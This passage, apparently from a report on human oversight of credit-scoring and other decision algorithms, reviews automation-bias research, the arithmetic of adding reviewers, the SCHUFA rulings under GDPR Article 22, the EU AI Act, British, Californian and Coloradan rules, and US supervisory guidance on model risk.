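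Suppose an applicant's true risk of default is 20%. Without a score, an official estimates it at 25% and refuses anyone above 22%. With a score, she correctly estimates the risk at 20%, but she has become more cautious and now refuses anyone above 18%, although nobody decided to make the policy stricter. The applicant is refused in both cases, but would have been approved if the official had used the better estimate with her original threshold. McLaughlin and Spiess describe a similar change in threshold caused by a recommendation, whereas Green and Chen's participants saw only an estimate of risk.

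Green and Chen recruited lay people online for both experiments. Loan officers have training and a professional reputation to protect, so they may behave differently. Green and Chen reply that finance professionals are also prone to the underlying habits, such as loss aversion, and were more prone to them than lay people in some experiments.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) uses this evidence to criticize the rules that govern oversight. He examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents. Some restrict only decisions that a machine makes entirely alone, so an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who signs. Others require that an official be free to depart from the algorithm. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, under which the official should also understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information.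 Green argues that people in most high-stakes settings are already free to override the algorithm and tend to use that freedom badly, and that research gives little reason to expect them to meet the other requirements.

If he is right, an oversight rule can do harm. An agency that doubts an algorithm should improve it or stop using it. A rule requiring human review gives the agency a reason to use it anyway, because the reviewer will supposedly catch the mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the blame falls on a junior official who did not choose the algorithm and cannot change it.

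Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. The court worried about errors and bias in such tools, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Eric Loomis, partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so a score that may only support sentences judges would have passed anyway has no use.

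The argument applies to lending too. If a credit model is too inaccurate to make decisions alone, an officer's signature does not make it more accurate. But Green argues that a model that leaves out something important should have the missing factor added or be abandoned, which is too strict for a lender. One of the Chinese loan officers recorded a son's offer to help with the interest, which no database will contain, and the trade-credit experiment suggests that such knowledge can improve on a model when public information is scarce. Much of Green's evidence about harmful overrides also comes from criminal courts, where a judge who detains someone against a model's recommendation may have misjudged the risk or may be willing to accept less of it.

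Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to publish the justification for public review and approval. He also complains that none of the policies he examined defines meaningful oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has since defined oversight as meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and as effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025). To show that it meets this standard, a bank has to compare decisions made with and without the reviewer, because counting signatures or overrides is not enough. The Joint Research Centre's bankers would have failed that comparison. The EU's AI Act, discussed in the next section, also requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

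### The call screeners who could see more than the score

The best evidence that people can protect others from a faulty model comes from a software error. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a predictive model trained on its records from 2010 to 2014. The model estimates two risks, that a child will have to leave home and that someone will call about the child again, and converts the higher one into a score from 1 to 20. If the score for leaving home is 18 or more, staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

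Because of the error, the software sometimes entered zeros for parts of a family's history, so staff saw a different score from the one the model would have produced with correct data. De-Arteaga and her co-authors recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff did up to December 2017.

Staff coped well with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those where the score understated the risk, but only around 30% of the others. The investigations suggest they were right, since social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second.

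Staff had more trouble with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of cases with the flag that required a supervisor's approval to drop them, and still investigated 57% when the flag was a mistake. At lower scores, overstating the risk made no clear difference to their decisions. If loan officers behave the same way, they will stop some bad loans that a faulty score would have let through, but most applicants wrongly marked as risky will still be denied a loan.

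The staff did take the model into account when choosing which calls to investigate. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the county introduced it, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among those the model would have flagged if its data had been correct.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did well partly because they still had the calls themselves and the county's records, which contained the correct family history even when the model had received zeros. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before there was a score, so they knew how to read the records. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had neither advantage. They could see that the generic model had marked an applicant down for being Italian, but they had no separate information about whether he would repay.

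In this study, a wrong score is one based on wrong data. We cannot tell from the results whether staff would notice that a correctly calculated score was a poor prediction, which would be harder because the records would look normal. Staff who listen to the call, read the file and make up their own minds will often depart from a faulty score without suspecting a fault. This is real protection, but only if staff keep doing the work that the score was supposed to save. De-Arteaga and her co-authors wonder whether people who start the job after the model is introduced will do as well.

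A lender can copy part of this arrangement by giving officers the bank statements, the accounts and a way to call the applicant, without passing everything through the software that feeds the model. Officers would have to spend time on every file, and most files will contain no error.

### Would a second reviewer help?

A reviewer has to correct a model's mistakes without overturning its correct recommendations, which are usually far more numerous. Suppose a bank's model is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reviewer overturns 60% of its wrong recommendations and 5% of its right ones. In every 100 cases she corrects 6 mistakes and introduces 4.5, so the error rate falls from 10% to 8.5%. If the bank then improves the model until it is wrong in only 5% of cases, the same overturn rates mean she corrects 3 mistakes and introduces 4.75. Her review now raises the error rate from 5% to 6.75%, so the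 bank would do better without it.

Writing *p* for the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* for the share of wrong ones the reviewer overturns and *f* for the share of right ones she overturns, review reduces the number of errors only if

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

This treats all errors as equally serious. A bank that considers a wrongful refusal worse than a bad loan, or the reverse, has to give the worse error more weight.

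A second reviewer helps less when some of the model's errors leave no trace in the file, because two people reading the same file will both miss them. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of all errors. If they did so independently, together they would catch 84%. But if 30% of errors are invisible in the file, each reviewer must be catching about 86% of the visible ones, and a second reviewer raises the total to only 69%.

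The result then depends on the rule for overriding. The table shows results for the model that is wrong in 10% of cases, assuming reviewers' mistaken overrides are independent.

| Arrangement | Wrong recommendations overturned | Right recommendations overturned | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| One reviewer | 60% | 5% | 8.5% |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 69% | 9.8% | 11.9% |
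| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 51% | 0.3% | 5.1% |

If either reviewer can override the model, the bank's decisions are worse than the model's, because the two reviewers together overturn so many good recommendations. Requiring both to agree on an override works much better here, even though they catch fewer errors. The benefit disappears if the second reviewer simply accepts what the first one says.

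Allegheny County's rule for its highest-risk cases resembles the last row, since a worker needed a supervisor's agreement to drop one. Workers and supervisors still dropped about a third of the flagged cases. The published results do not separate the supervisor's contribution from the worker's, so they cannot show whether two people caught more errors than one would have. Requiring a supervisor's agreement could also discourage a worker from proposing an override she believes in, for much the same reason that McLaughlin and Spiess's officers fear an audit.

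Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study and in Green and Chen's worked alone with the model, so the results do not show whether discussion would have helped. BancaMia's committees discussed their cases, but the trial did not test whether they would notice a wrong score. The earlier arithmetic on shared briefings is a reason for caution about relying on a committee's agreement. Noticing an error also does not determine what a committee will do about it, as a later section shows with a coding error that the rating agency Moody's knew about.

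### Remedies and what they cost

Telling people to be careful does not seem to work very well. Green cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. The Joint Research Centre's warning about discrimination did not make people less likely to follow the generic model either.

Making people answer for their decisions is more promising. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. But if a bank's auditors question only overrides that go wrong, officers will learn to agree with the model. Asking officers to also explain some of the recommendations they followed would give them a reason to examine recommendations before accepting them. A bank may be tempted to skip this because it takes time on files that nobody has complained about.

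#### Judging before seeing the output

If an officer writes down her own view before she sees the score, the score cannot influence her at that stage, and the bank gets a record of what she would have done alone. BancaMia's committees responded to scoring mostly before they saw the score, and hardly ever changed their minds afterwards. This did little harm with a conventional score based on information they already had. But if a model captures something the officer does not know, her reluctance to abandon her first answer could lead her to ignore good advice.

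First judgements also take time. If each one takes three minutes, an officer with forty files a day needs two more hours. Asking for a first judgement on only four files, chosen at random, takes twelve minutes a day. Over some months, that is enough to estimate the model's influence, but it leaves the other thirty-six decisions each day unprotected from it.

#### Explanations

The research Green reviews mostly suggests that explaining how a model reached its answer does not help people spot its mistakes, although many oversight rules are based on the assumption that it does. In several experiments, explanations did not help people use predictions better, and in some they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green also cites a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people were less able to detect and correct a model's errors when the model was transparent.

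The Joint Research Centre's participants also saw explanations of the models' predictions. These came from LIME, a method that estimates how much each characteristic pushed an individual prediction up or down, and appeared as plus and minus signs next to the applicant's details. Participants could see from the signs that the generic model was marking women and Italians down, but they still followed it as often as the fair one.

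Explanations did help the loan evaluators in Tian Lu's field experiment, described in the previous section, decide when to override the algorithm. Lu told ASU News that this came from "sensitivity to inconsistency" rather than general scepticism about AI, and that it allowed the evaluators and the algorithm together to outperform either alone.

The difference may be that Lu's evaluators could use an explanation to find a mistake, while the other participants learned only that the model was working as designed from a minus sign next to "Italian". They then had to decide whether to object, and may have thought it was not their place. Some explanations will also hide a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if Allegheny County's model had listed its inputs, staff might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records. A bank that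 adds explanations should therefore test whether its officers catch more errors with them than without, because officers may like an explanation that makes their decisions worse.

#### Planted errors

None of these experiments tested planted errors as a remedy, but the fault in Allegheny County shows how much a bank could learn by planting them. The bank would give officers some files with scores it knows are wrong, mixed with files whose scores are correct, and count how many of each they overturn. It could then measure both *h* and *f* in the formula above, which it cannot do with an ordinary override rate.

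The bank should use closed files, so that no applicant gets a decision based on a false score. De-Arteaga and her colleagues similarly remark that a randomized trial of wrong scores would have been unethical in child welfare. The test also needs a fairly large number of files. If officers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. At twenty minutes a file, those 50 take about 17 hours, and the bank needs at least as many correct files for comparison. Officers who know they are being tested, or who meet far more errors than usual, will probably look harder than they normally do. The test may also miss the most dangerous errors, because the bank can only plant kinds of mistake it has already thought of.

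#### A challenger model

Another option is to run a second model on the same applicants and send human reviewers the cases where the two disagree. The Joint Research Centre's fair and generic models can illustrate this, although the researchers did not use them this way. Both made yes-or-no predictions on loans, with error rates of 15.5% and 8.3%. When two such models disagree, exactly one is wrong. These two must therefore have disagreed on at least 7.2% of applicants, and could have disagreed on as many as 23.8% if they never made the same mistake.

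Reviewing those cases would direct attention to applicants whose result might depend on gender or nationality. But an error that both models make produces no disagreement, and two models trained on the same past loans will probably share many errors. The fair model could make all the mistakes in the generic model's 8.3%, and a reviewer would then see none of them. A challenger that uses different data is more likely to expose such mistakes, though the bank then has to buy, test and maintain a second model with its own data supply. The challenger might still miss a fault like Allegheny County's if both models drew on the same faulty feed. Automatically comparing the values the model receives with the original records would be a cheaper way to catch that kind of fault than a second model or a more careful officer.

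#### An assigned dissenter

A committee can also appoint one member to argue against the recommendation. This could help when every member has read the same memo, because the dissenter has a reason to look for what it left out. It could also cause the kind of excessive disagreement that did harm in Lu's study, *The Power of Disagreement*. A dissenter who must object to every file will object to many good recommendations, and her colleagues may learn to discount what she says.

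It would probably be better to ask her to look for specific problems, such as contradictory reasons or a figure in the memo that does not match the accounts, and to let her report that she found none. She would need the original file and time to read it before the meeting. If each of eight loans takes thirty minutes, the review takes one experienced committee member half a working day for every meeting.

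## When does the law treat a model's output as the decision itself?

In July 2018, a woman in Germany applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 consumer loan. The bank requested a score from SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit bureau, whose program rated her at 85.96%. TeamBank classed this as a "significantly increased to high risk" and turned her down, although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment. These details come from PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, which covers the final ruling, seven years later, of the court that heard her case. During the case, the European Union's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be a decision, even if a bank makes the formal one.

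The woman had asked SCHUFA to explain the score and to erase data she believed to be wrong. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA in 2020. The woman appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret the law. The CJEU answered on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21.

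### Where the Court located the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorizes them, or if the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, the person must have safeguards, such as the right to have a human step in and the right to contest the decision.

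Noguera writes in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that companies had generally assumed Article 22 did not apply if a person made the final decision. In this case, she adds, a bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan.

The CJEU set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's program calculated the score automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is insufficient. They concluded that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

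The outcome depended on which act the judges treated as the decision. The bank employee who refused the application counts as human involvement if the decision is the refusal, but not if it is the score, because nobody at the bank can take part in SCHUFA's calculation. In that case, the employee's work matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score.

The CJEU also considered what would happen if it treated the score only as preparation for the bank's decision. Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. SCHUFA could have refused to give the loan applicant this information because it had not made the decision. The bank might have owed her an explanation, but could not have given one because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The court called this a gap in legal protection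 and saw a risk that companies would use it to get around Article 22.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the ruling attaches legal duties to real authority over a loan, whoever has the formal authority. A SCHUFA score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The only possible basis for an exception was a German provision on scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this provision was compatible with EU law, because it regulated how companies use scores, not how bureaus produce them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but warned that without a valid exception SCHUFA would be breaking the law.

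### How much rests on "almost all cases"

The CJEU accepted the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave without examining any lending data, and its ruling applies only where that description is true. Boardman and Lölfing question the description in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, because credit bureaus typically tell lenders in their contracts to consider other factors too. They infer that a score falls outside Article 22 if lenders give significant weight to something else. That is a fair reading of the judgment, but a contract is weak evidence of what a busy loan officer does.

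The finding also leaves some doubt about what the test measures. Officers might have refused most of the same applicants without the score, so a refusal rate, like an agreement rate, does not show how much the score influenced their decisions.

The Wiesbaden court had gone further than the CJEU. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, it observed that a poor score almost always led to refusal, even where the loan otherwise looked worthwhile. This implies that the score influenced the decision, because the bank would have lent without it. The CJEU repeated only that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A later court could therefore find support for asking either how often refusals follow poor scores or how often poor scores cause them.

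It is also unclear whether a score counts as a decision if a poor one leads to refusal in 60% of cases, because the judges used the phrases "draws strongly" and "determining role" without giving a number. *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) points out that the same score could be a decision at a bank that uses nothing else but not at one that treats it as one item among several. This is difficult for the bureau, which has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it doesn't yet know how a lender will use the score. One solution would be to treat every credit bureau's score as a decision. The article mentions the United States as a possible model, since bureaus there must disclose a consumer's score and the main factors that lowered it, however lenders use it.

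It is also unclear whether the CJEU's reasoning applies to a bank that builds its own model. The court saw a gap in protection in a case with three parties, where one company held the explanation and another made the formal decision. A bank that both calculates the score and refuses the loan has all the information, so a court might see no need to treat the score as a separate decision. It would then ask whether the refusal itself was solely automated, and the employee's part in it would matter again.

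### What German courts did with the test

German courts soon disagreed about who had to prove that a score was decisive. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a company that pays for scores relies on them, unless SCHUFA could show otherwise. PayTechLaw reports that this court awarded the claimant €3,000, and that another court, in Bamberg, awarded €1,000 after reading letters from banks. The higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg required specific proof that the score had determined the individual decision. They rejected any general presumption, partly because lending rules already require banks to consider income, collateral and assets.

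The Wiesbaden court gave its final ruling in the original case on 19 November 2025. It found that TeamBank relied on the score heavily enough for it to count as the decision itself, PPC Land reports, although the bank had argued that the score was only one factor among many, alongside checks on income and existing debts. TeamBank used a version of the score that drew on the bank's own record of defaults, because the standard version did not predict well enough for the riskier customers this type of loan attracted. The judges reasoned that a bank was unlikely to commission such a model and then give it little weight. They applied the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2025), on how much a credit bureau has to explain, and ordered the Hesse commissioner to make SCHUFA explain the woman's score to her individually.

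The court's inference is plausible, but a bank may also buy a better score so that its officers can compare their own view with something reliable, as BancaMia's committees did. A model's specialization is better evidence of how useful the bank expected it to be than of what its staff do when they disagree with it.

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice settled much of the dispute over proof. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores, and a higher court in Dresden had ordered it to disclose more, including the weights of its criteria. The federal judges overturned those orders and sent the cases back because the Dresden court had not checked whether the scores were decisive for any contract. dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that claimants must in principle prove that a score was decisive, but that doing so is now considerably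 easier. If SCHUFA sent a company a score and the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time, courts will presume the score was decisive. SCHUFA can try to rebut this presumption, according to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026).

This presumption could cover many refusals. TeamBank told the Hesse commissioner that it requests a score for every application, so every applicant it turns down can show that a score arrived shortly before the refusal. Some would have been refused anyway, for example because they had no income. To rebut the presumption in such a case, SCHUFA would probably need the bank's own records. The most convincing records would show what officers decided on similar applications without a score, but few banks have collected that information.

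Both sides could claim a success. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) quotes SCHUFA's view that the ruling confirmed its practice on the main points, although the judges also found its 2023 explanations inadequate. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) emphasizes that consumers now have a workable way to prove their case. netzpolitik.org's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* welcomes the presumption but objects that people can demand an explanation only after they have been refused a loan or a flat because of a score. The ruling does not help someone who wants to find an error before applying.

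German legislation will partly remove this restriction. Blasek (2025) notes that an earlier bill to regulate scoring lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term, but an amended Federal Data Protection Act takes effect on 20 November 2026. Reuters reports that the amended act requires SCHUFA to explain its calculations whether or not the person has suffered a disadvantage. PayTechLaw describes the proposed section 37a as an attempt to create a legal basis for scoring under Article 22, and leaves open whether it would satisfy EU law. In March 2026, SCHUFA also began using a simpler score that consumers can calculate from twelve criteria. This makes mistakes easier to find, but lenders can rely on the new score just as heavily.

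In November 2025 the European Commission proposed GDPR amendments that would substantially alter Article 22's rules on automated decisions, though PPC Land notes that legislators still had to approve them.

### The AI Act starts from a list

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates a system according to its intended purpose, so nobody has to prove that it determined a particular loan decision. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, but not companies, and establishing their credit scores. The list excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

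Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
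- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets the last condition, which seems to fit any score that goes to a committee. *Profiling* means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict her economic situation or reliability. The CJEU readily found that SCHUFA's scoring met this definition. A lender therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by showing that its committee often disagrees with the score, although the same evidence could take the score outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

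The exemption is harder to apply to a language model that drafts memos about individual borrowers. A program that only puts payslips in date order is probably exempt, but it loses the exemption if it writes that the applicant manages her money well, because it is then evaluating her. A summary that contains no evaluation but leaves out a missed payment falls between these cases. Its provider could plausibly call it preparatory work, even though the omission might decide whether she gets the loan.

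Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for people's decisions. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

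Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but the duty is modest. A provider has to make it possible for officers to be aware of the bias, which a training course and a notice on the screen might achieve. This probably wouldn't change their decisions, because bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study followed a discriminatory model just as often after a warning. Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a result separately, but only for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, so a bank can leave a credit score to one reviewer.

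These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Act does not exempt banks, though they can meet some of its requirements through the internal controls they must already have under financial law. It exempts most systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 may therefore be able to use it for years without meeting Article 14.

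### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The restrictions on such decisions are looser than in the EU, though financial firms are not exempt from them. A lender may make these decisions without fitting one of the EU's three exceptions, provided it does not rely on especially sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. It must tell the applicant about the decision and let her respond, ask for a human to step in, and contest the result.

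British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU. If they followed it, a credit bureau's score could count as the decision in Britain too, and the lender's staff would act too late to provide human involvement. The new definition does not settle this, because it covers what makes a decision automated but not which of several steps is the decision.

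The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The agency defines substantial replacement as using an output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered outputs that served as a key factor in a human's decision. The agency dropped that provision, which removed most upstream models from the rules.

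The California definition is more specific than the British one, but it describes a procedure, not a result. An officer who reads the whole file, considers the score and then makes the decision worse has still provided human involvement under that definition. By contrast, the European Data Protection Supervisor's definition of meaningful oversight depends on whether the person improves the quality of decisions.

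The California rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Those decisions include granting or refusing loans, but most consumer lending falls outside the rules because the state's privacy statute excludes personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on how financial firms handle customers' data. The exclusion depends on the data, not the kind of firm, so a bank that uses a model to choose among job applicants still has to comply. The rules may also cover loans to sole traders, because the federal law protects only information about people who borrow for personal, family or household purposes.

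Colorado has moved furthest from asking whether a human was present. In May 2026 it repealed its 2024 AI law and passed a narrower one, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The new law covers technology that processes personal data and is used to "materially influence" an important decision about someone, including decisions on loans. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking, recommending or otherwise meaningfully altering how people make the decision. This is close to what economists mean by influence, although they would measure it over many cases, while a court may have to decide whether it occurred in a single case.

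Under this test, the law still covers a model when a human reviews its output. A consumer who gets an unfavourable result can ask for "meaningful human review", which the lender must offer to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, consider the available primary evidence, have enough information to understand the output, and have the authority to override the decision. She must also not default to the system's output, and how often she agrees with it is not enough to show whether she does.

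The Colorado law mostly does not cover influence through summaries. It excludes tools that people use only to summarize, organize, draft or present information for human review of administrative processing. A separate exclusion covers presenting information without producing a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences a decision. A language model could therefore leave the most important fact out of its summary of a borrower's file and arguably remain outside the law. A crude score that officers rarely consult might still be covered. The state's attorney general may issue rules on what counts as material influence, including examples and presumptions, which could narrow this gap.

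Colorado's new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The repealed act treated banks as compliant if regulators examined them under equivalent rules, but the new law has no such general exemption. Lenders can use the notices they already send under federal credit law if these contain what Colorado requires, and insurers that follow the state's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business.

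### Three outputs under five tests

The tests can lead to different conclusions about the same model. The table shows how they apply to a score with a fixed cut-off, a score in a committee's file on an individual borrower, and an inflation forecast.

| Test | Score with a fixed cut-off | Score as one item in a committee file | Inflation forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies | Applies if the committee draws strongly on the score | Does not apply |
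| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Apply from December 2027 | Apply from December 2027 | Do not apply |
| British data law | Safeguards apply | Safeguards do not apply if the committee's involvement is meaningful | Does not apply |
| California rules | Meets the definition, but most consumer loans are exempt | Outside the definition if members analyze the score and the rest of the file | Do not apply |
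| Colorado law | Applies | Probably applies | Does not apply |

#### The fixed cut-off

Suppose a lender automatically refuses everyone whose score is below 90%, and an employee signs the letters. Her signature makes no difference under any of the tests, because she doesn't consider the cases or change any of the outcomes. PayTechLaw warns that using a SCHUFA score as a knock-out criterion in this way risks triggering Article 22. German claimants have so far sued only SCHUFA, but the lender would also have to tell applicants about the automated decision and let them contest it.

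The lender might respond by letting the employee make exceptions. If she approves five of every 1,000 applicants whose scores call for refusal, the score still leads to refusal in 99.5% of those cases, which is surely "almost all". If she approves 300, the lender has a much better argument that Article 22 does not apply. But exceptions help the bank and its customers only if she chooses them well, and the test does not depend on how well she chooses. A lender could therefore stay outside Article 22 by making enough poor overrides, so a court should not consider only the number of exceptions.

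#### The committee file

Suppose a committee refuses 60 of every 100 applicants with poor scores and 20 of every 100 with good ones. The score may cause much of the difference, or the committee may be responding to missed payments that also lowered the score. If the members read the accounts and discuss them, the British and California rules probably do not cover the loan. Colorado's law would apply if the score helped to change the outcome, which is likely at least for borderline applicants. The AI Act would apply regardless, because the model profiles people.

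It is less clear how Article 22 applies. A refusal rate of 60% is far short of almost all cases, and PayTechLaw advises lenders who want to avoid the rule to document a broad assessment in which the score plays only a supporting role. But in Germany, a refused applicant could rely on the Federal Court of Justice's presumption if the refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score. SCHUFA would then have to persuade a court that the committee had other reasons. Minutes that record only the vote would be little help, a problem discussed in the later section on records.

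These tests also apply only to individual borrowers. The GDPR protects natural persons, and the AI Act's entry on credit scoring covers only them. Both therefore protect a restaurant owner who borrows in her own name, as many small traders do, but not a company. The €5 million company loan in the earlier example, where the memo left out the contract behind 45% of sales, falls outside both laws, even if the model wrote the memo alone and the committee approved it without discussion.

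#### The inflation forecast

Wide reach and strong influence do not bring an inflation forecast within the five tests. A forecast can affect far more people than any credit score. If it persuades a central bank to raise its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, someone with a variable-rate mortgage of €200,000 could pay about €500 more a year. The forecast might also influence the bank's committee more strongly than a score influences a lender.

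One reason is that some models use no personal data. The European Central Bank's forest, for example, uses indicators for the whole economy, such as wages and unemployment. But the BIS has described a model that uses social media messages to measure inflation expectations. Those messages may well contain personal data, so ordinary privacy rules could apply to collecting them. The result is still a figure about the economy, not an evaluation of anyone who wrote a message. Article 22 concerns decisions about a particular person, and Colorado's law concerns outputs used in decisions about an individual. The AI Act can apply to public bodies as well as companies, but its list of high-risk uses does not include monetary policy.

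The remedies would not fit monetary policy either. A refused borrower can ask which facts about her lowered the score, correct them and have someone reconsider her application. An inflation forecast contains no facts about an individual mortgage holder that she could correct, and a central bank cannot set a different policy rate for her if she objects. She needs assurance that the committee understood the forecast and could have rejected it. Laws that begin with an individual's complaint are poorly suited to providing that assurance, because the same decision affects everyone and any error would not be in an individual's file.

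## What do bank supervisors require of a model that only advises?

The company that applied for a €5 million loan fell outside both the GDPR and the AI Act, but supervisors' rules on model risk would probably still cover a model that scored its application. These rules exist to protect the bank from its own mistakes, so they apply to the model and its use regardless of who the borrower is or who signs the loan.

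In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused outputs, and it included "informing business decisions" in its list of uses. A bank therefore could not exempt a score from the guidance because a committee made the final decision. An example of misuse is a committee relying on a model of first-year payments to judge a ten-year loan.

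The Federal Reserve and OCC also considered the model to include the report that presents the estimate, along with the data and the calculation. A bank that followed the guidance would test the screen or memo where its committee read the score. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance in April 2026, but most of the cycle it described remains in use.

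### One credit model from inventory to retirement

Suppose an American bank with $60 billion in assets builds a machine-learning model to estimate the chance that a small company will default within a year. A credit committee sees the estimate and decides whether to lend.

The bank starts by entering the model in its inventory. Under the 2011 guidance, the entry describes the model's purpose, inputs, use and restrictions, and names the people responsible for developing and validating it. If the entry gives the use only as "supports lending", a validator has little to check. A more useful entry would state that the committee sees the estimate before discussing loans of up to $500,000 and does not use it to set interest rates.

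The bank then rates the model's materiality, which determines how much testing the model gets. The Federal Reserve's current *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* bases materiality on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how significant the output is to the bank's decisions. A bank can measure exposure by the size of the portfolio, so if this model informs $2 billion of lending, it will probably get a high rating.

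The developers then have to show that the model works. They explain why they chose their data and method, and identify any gaps. Here the data cover only companies that received loans, so they provide little information about those the bank refused. The developers also test the model on loans from a later period. Suppose it gave each of 800 loans a 4% chance of default, which implies about 32 defaults, but 48 defaulted. If the 4% estimate were right and defaults were independent, 48 or more would occur less than 1% of the time.

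The model may still rank companies in the right order. If the bank used it only to refuse every company above a cut-off, the bank could correct the problem by moving the cut-off. But a committee member who reads "4%" will weigh that number against what she knows about the company, so the number has to be right. An advisory model can therefore need a stricter test of accuracy than an automatic one.

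*Validation* is testing by people independent of the developers. In 2011 the agencies wanted validators who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the result. In this example, the validators compare the model with a simpler one and change its inputs slightly to see whether the estimates jump. They also recommend that the committee's screen show a range instead of the single percentage it now shows, which can look more precise than it is.

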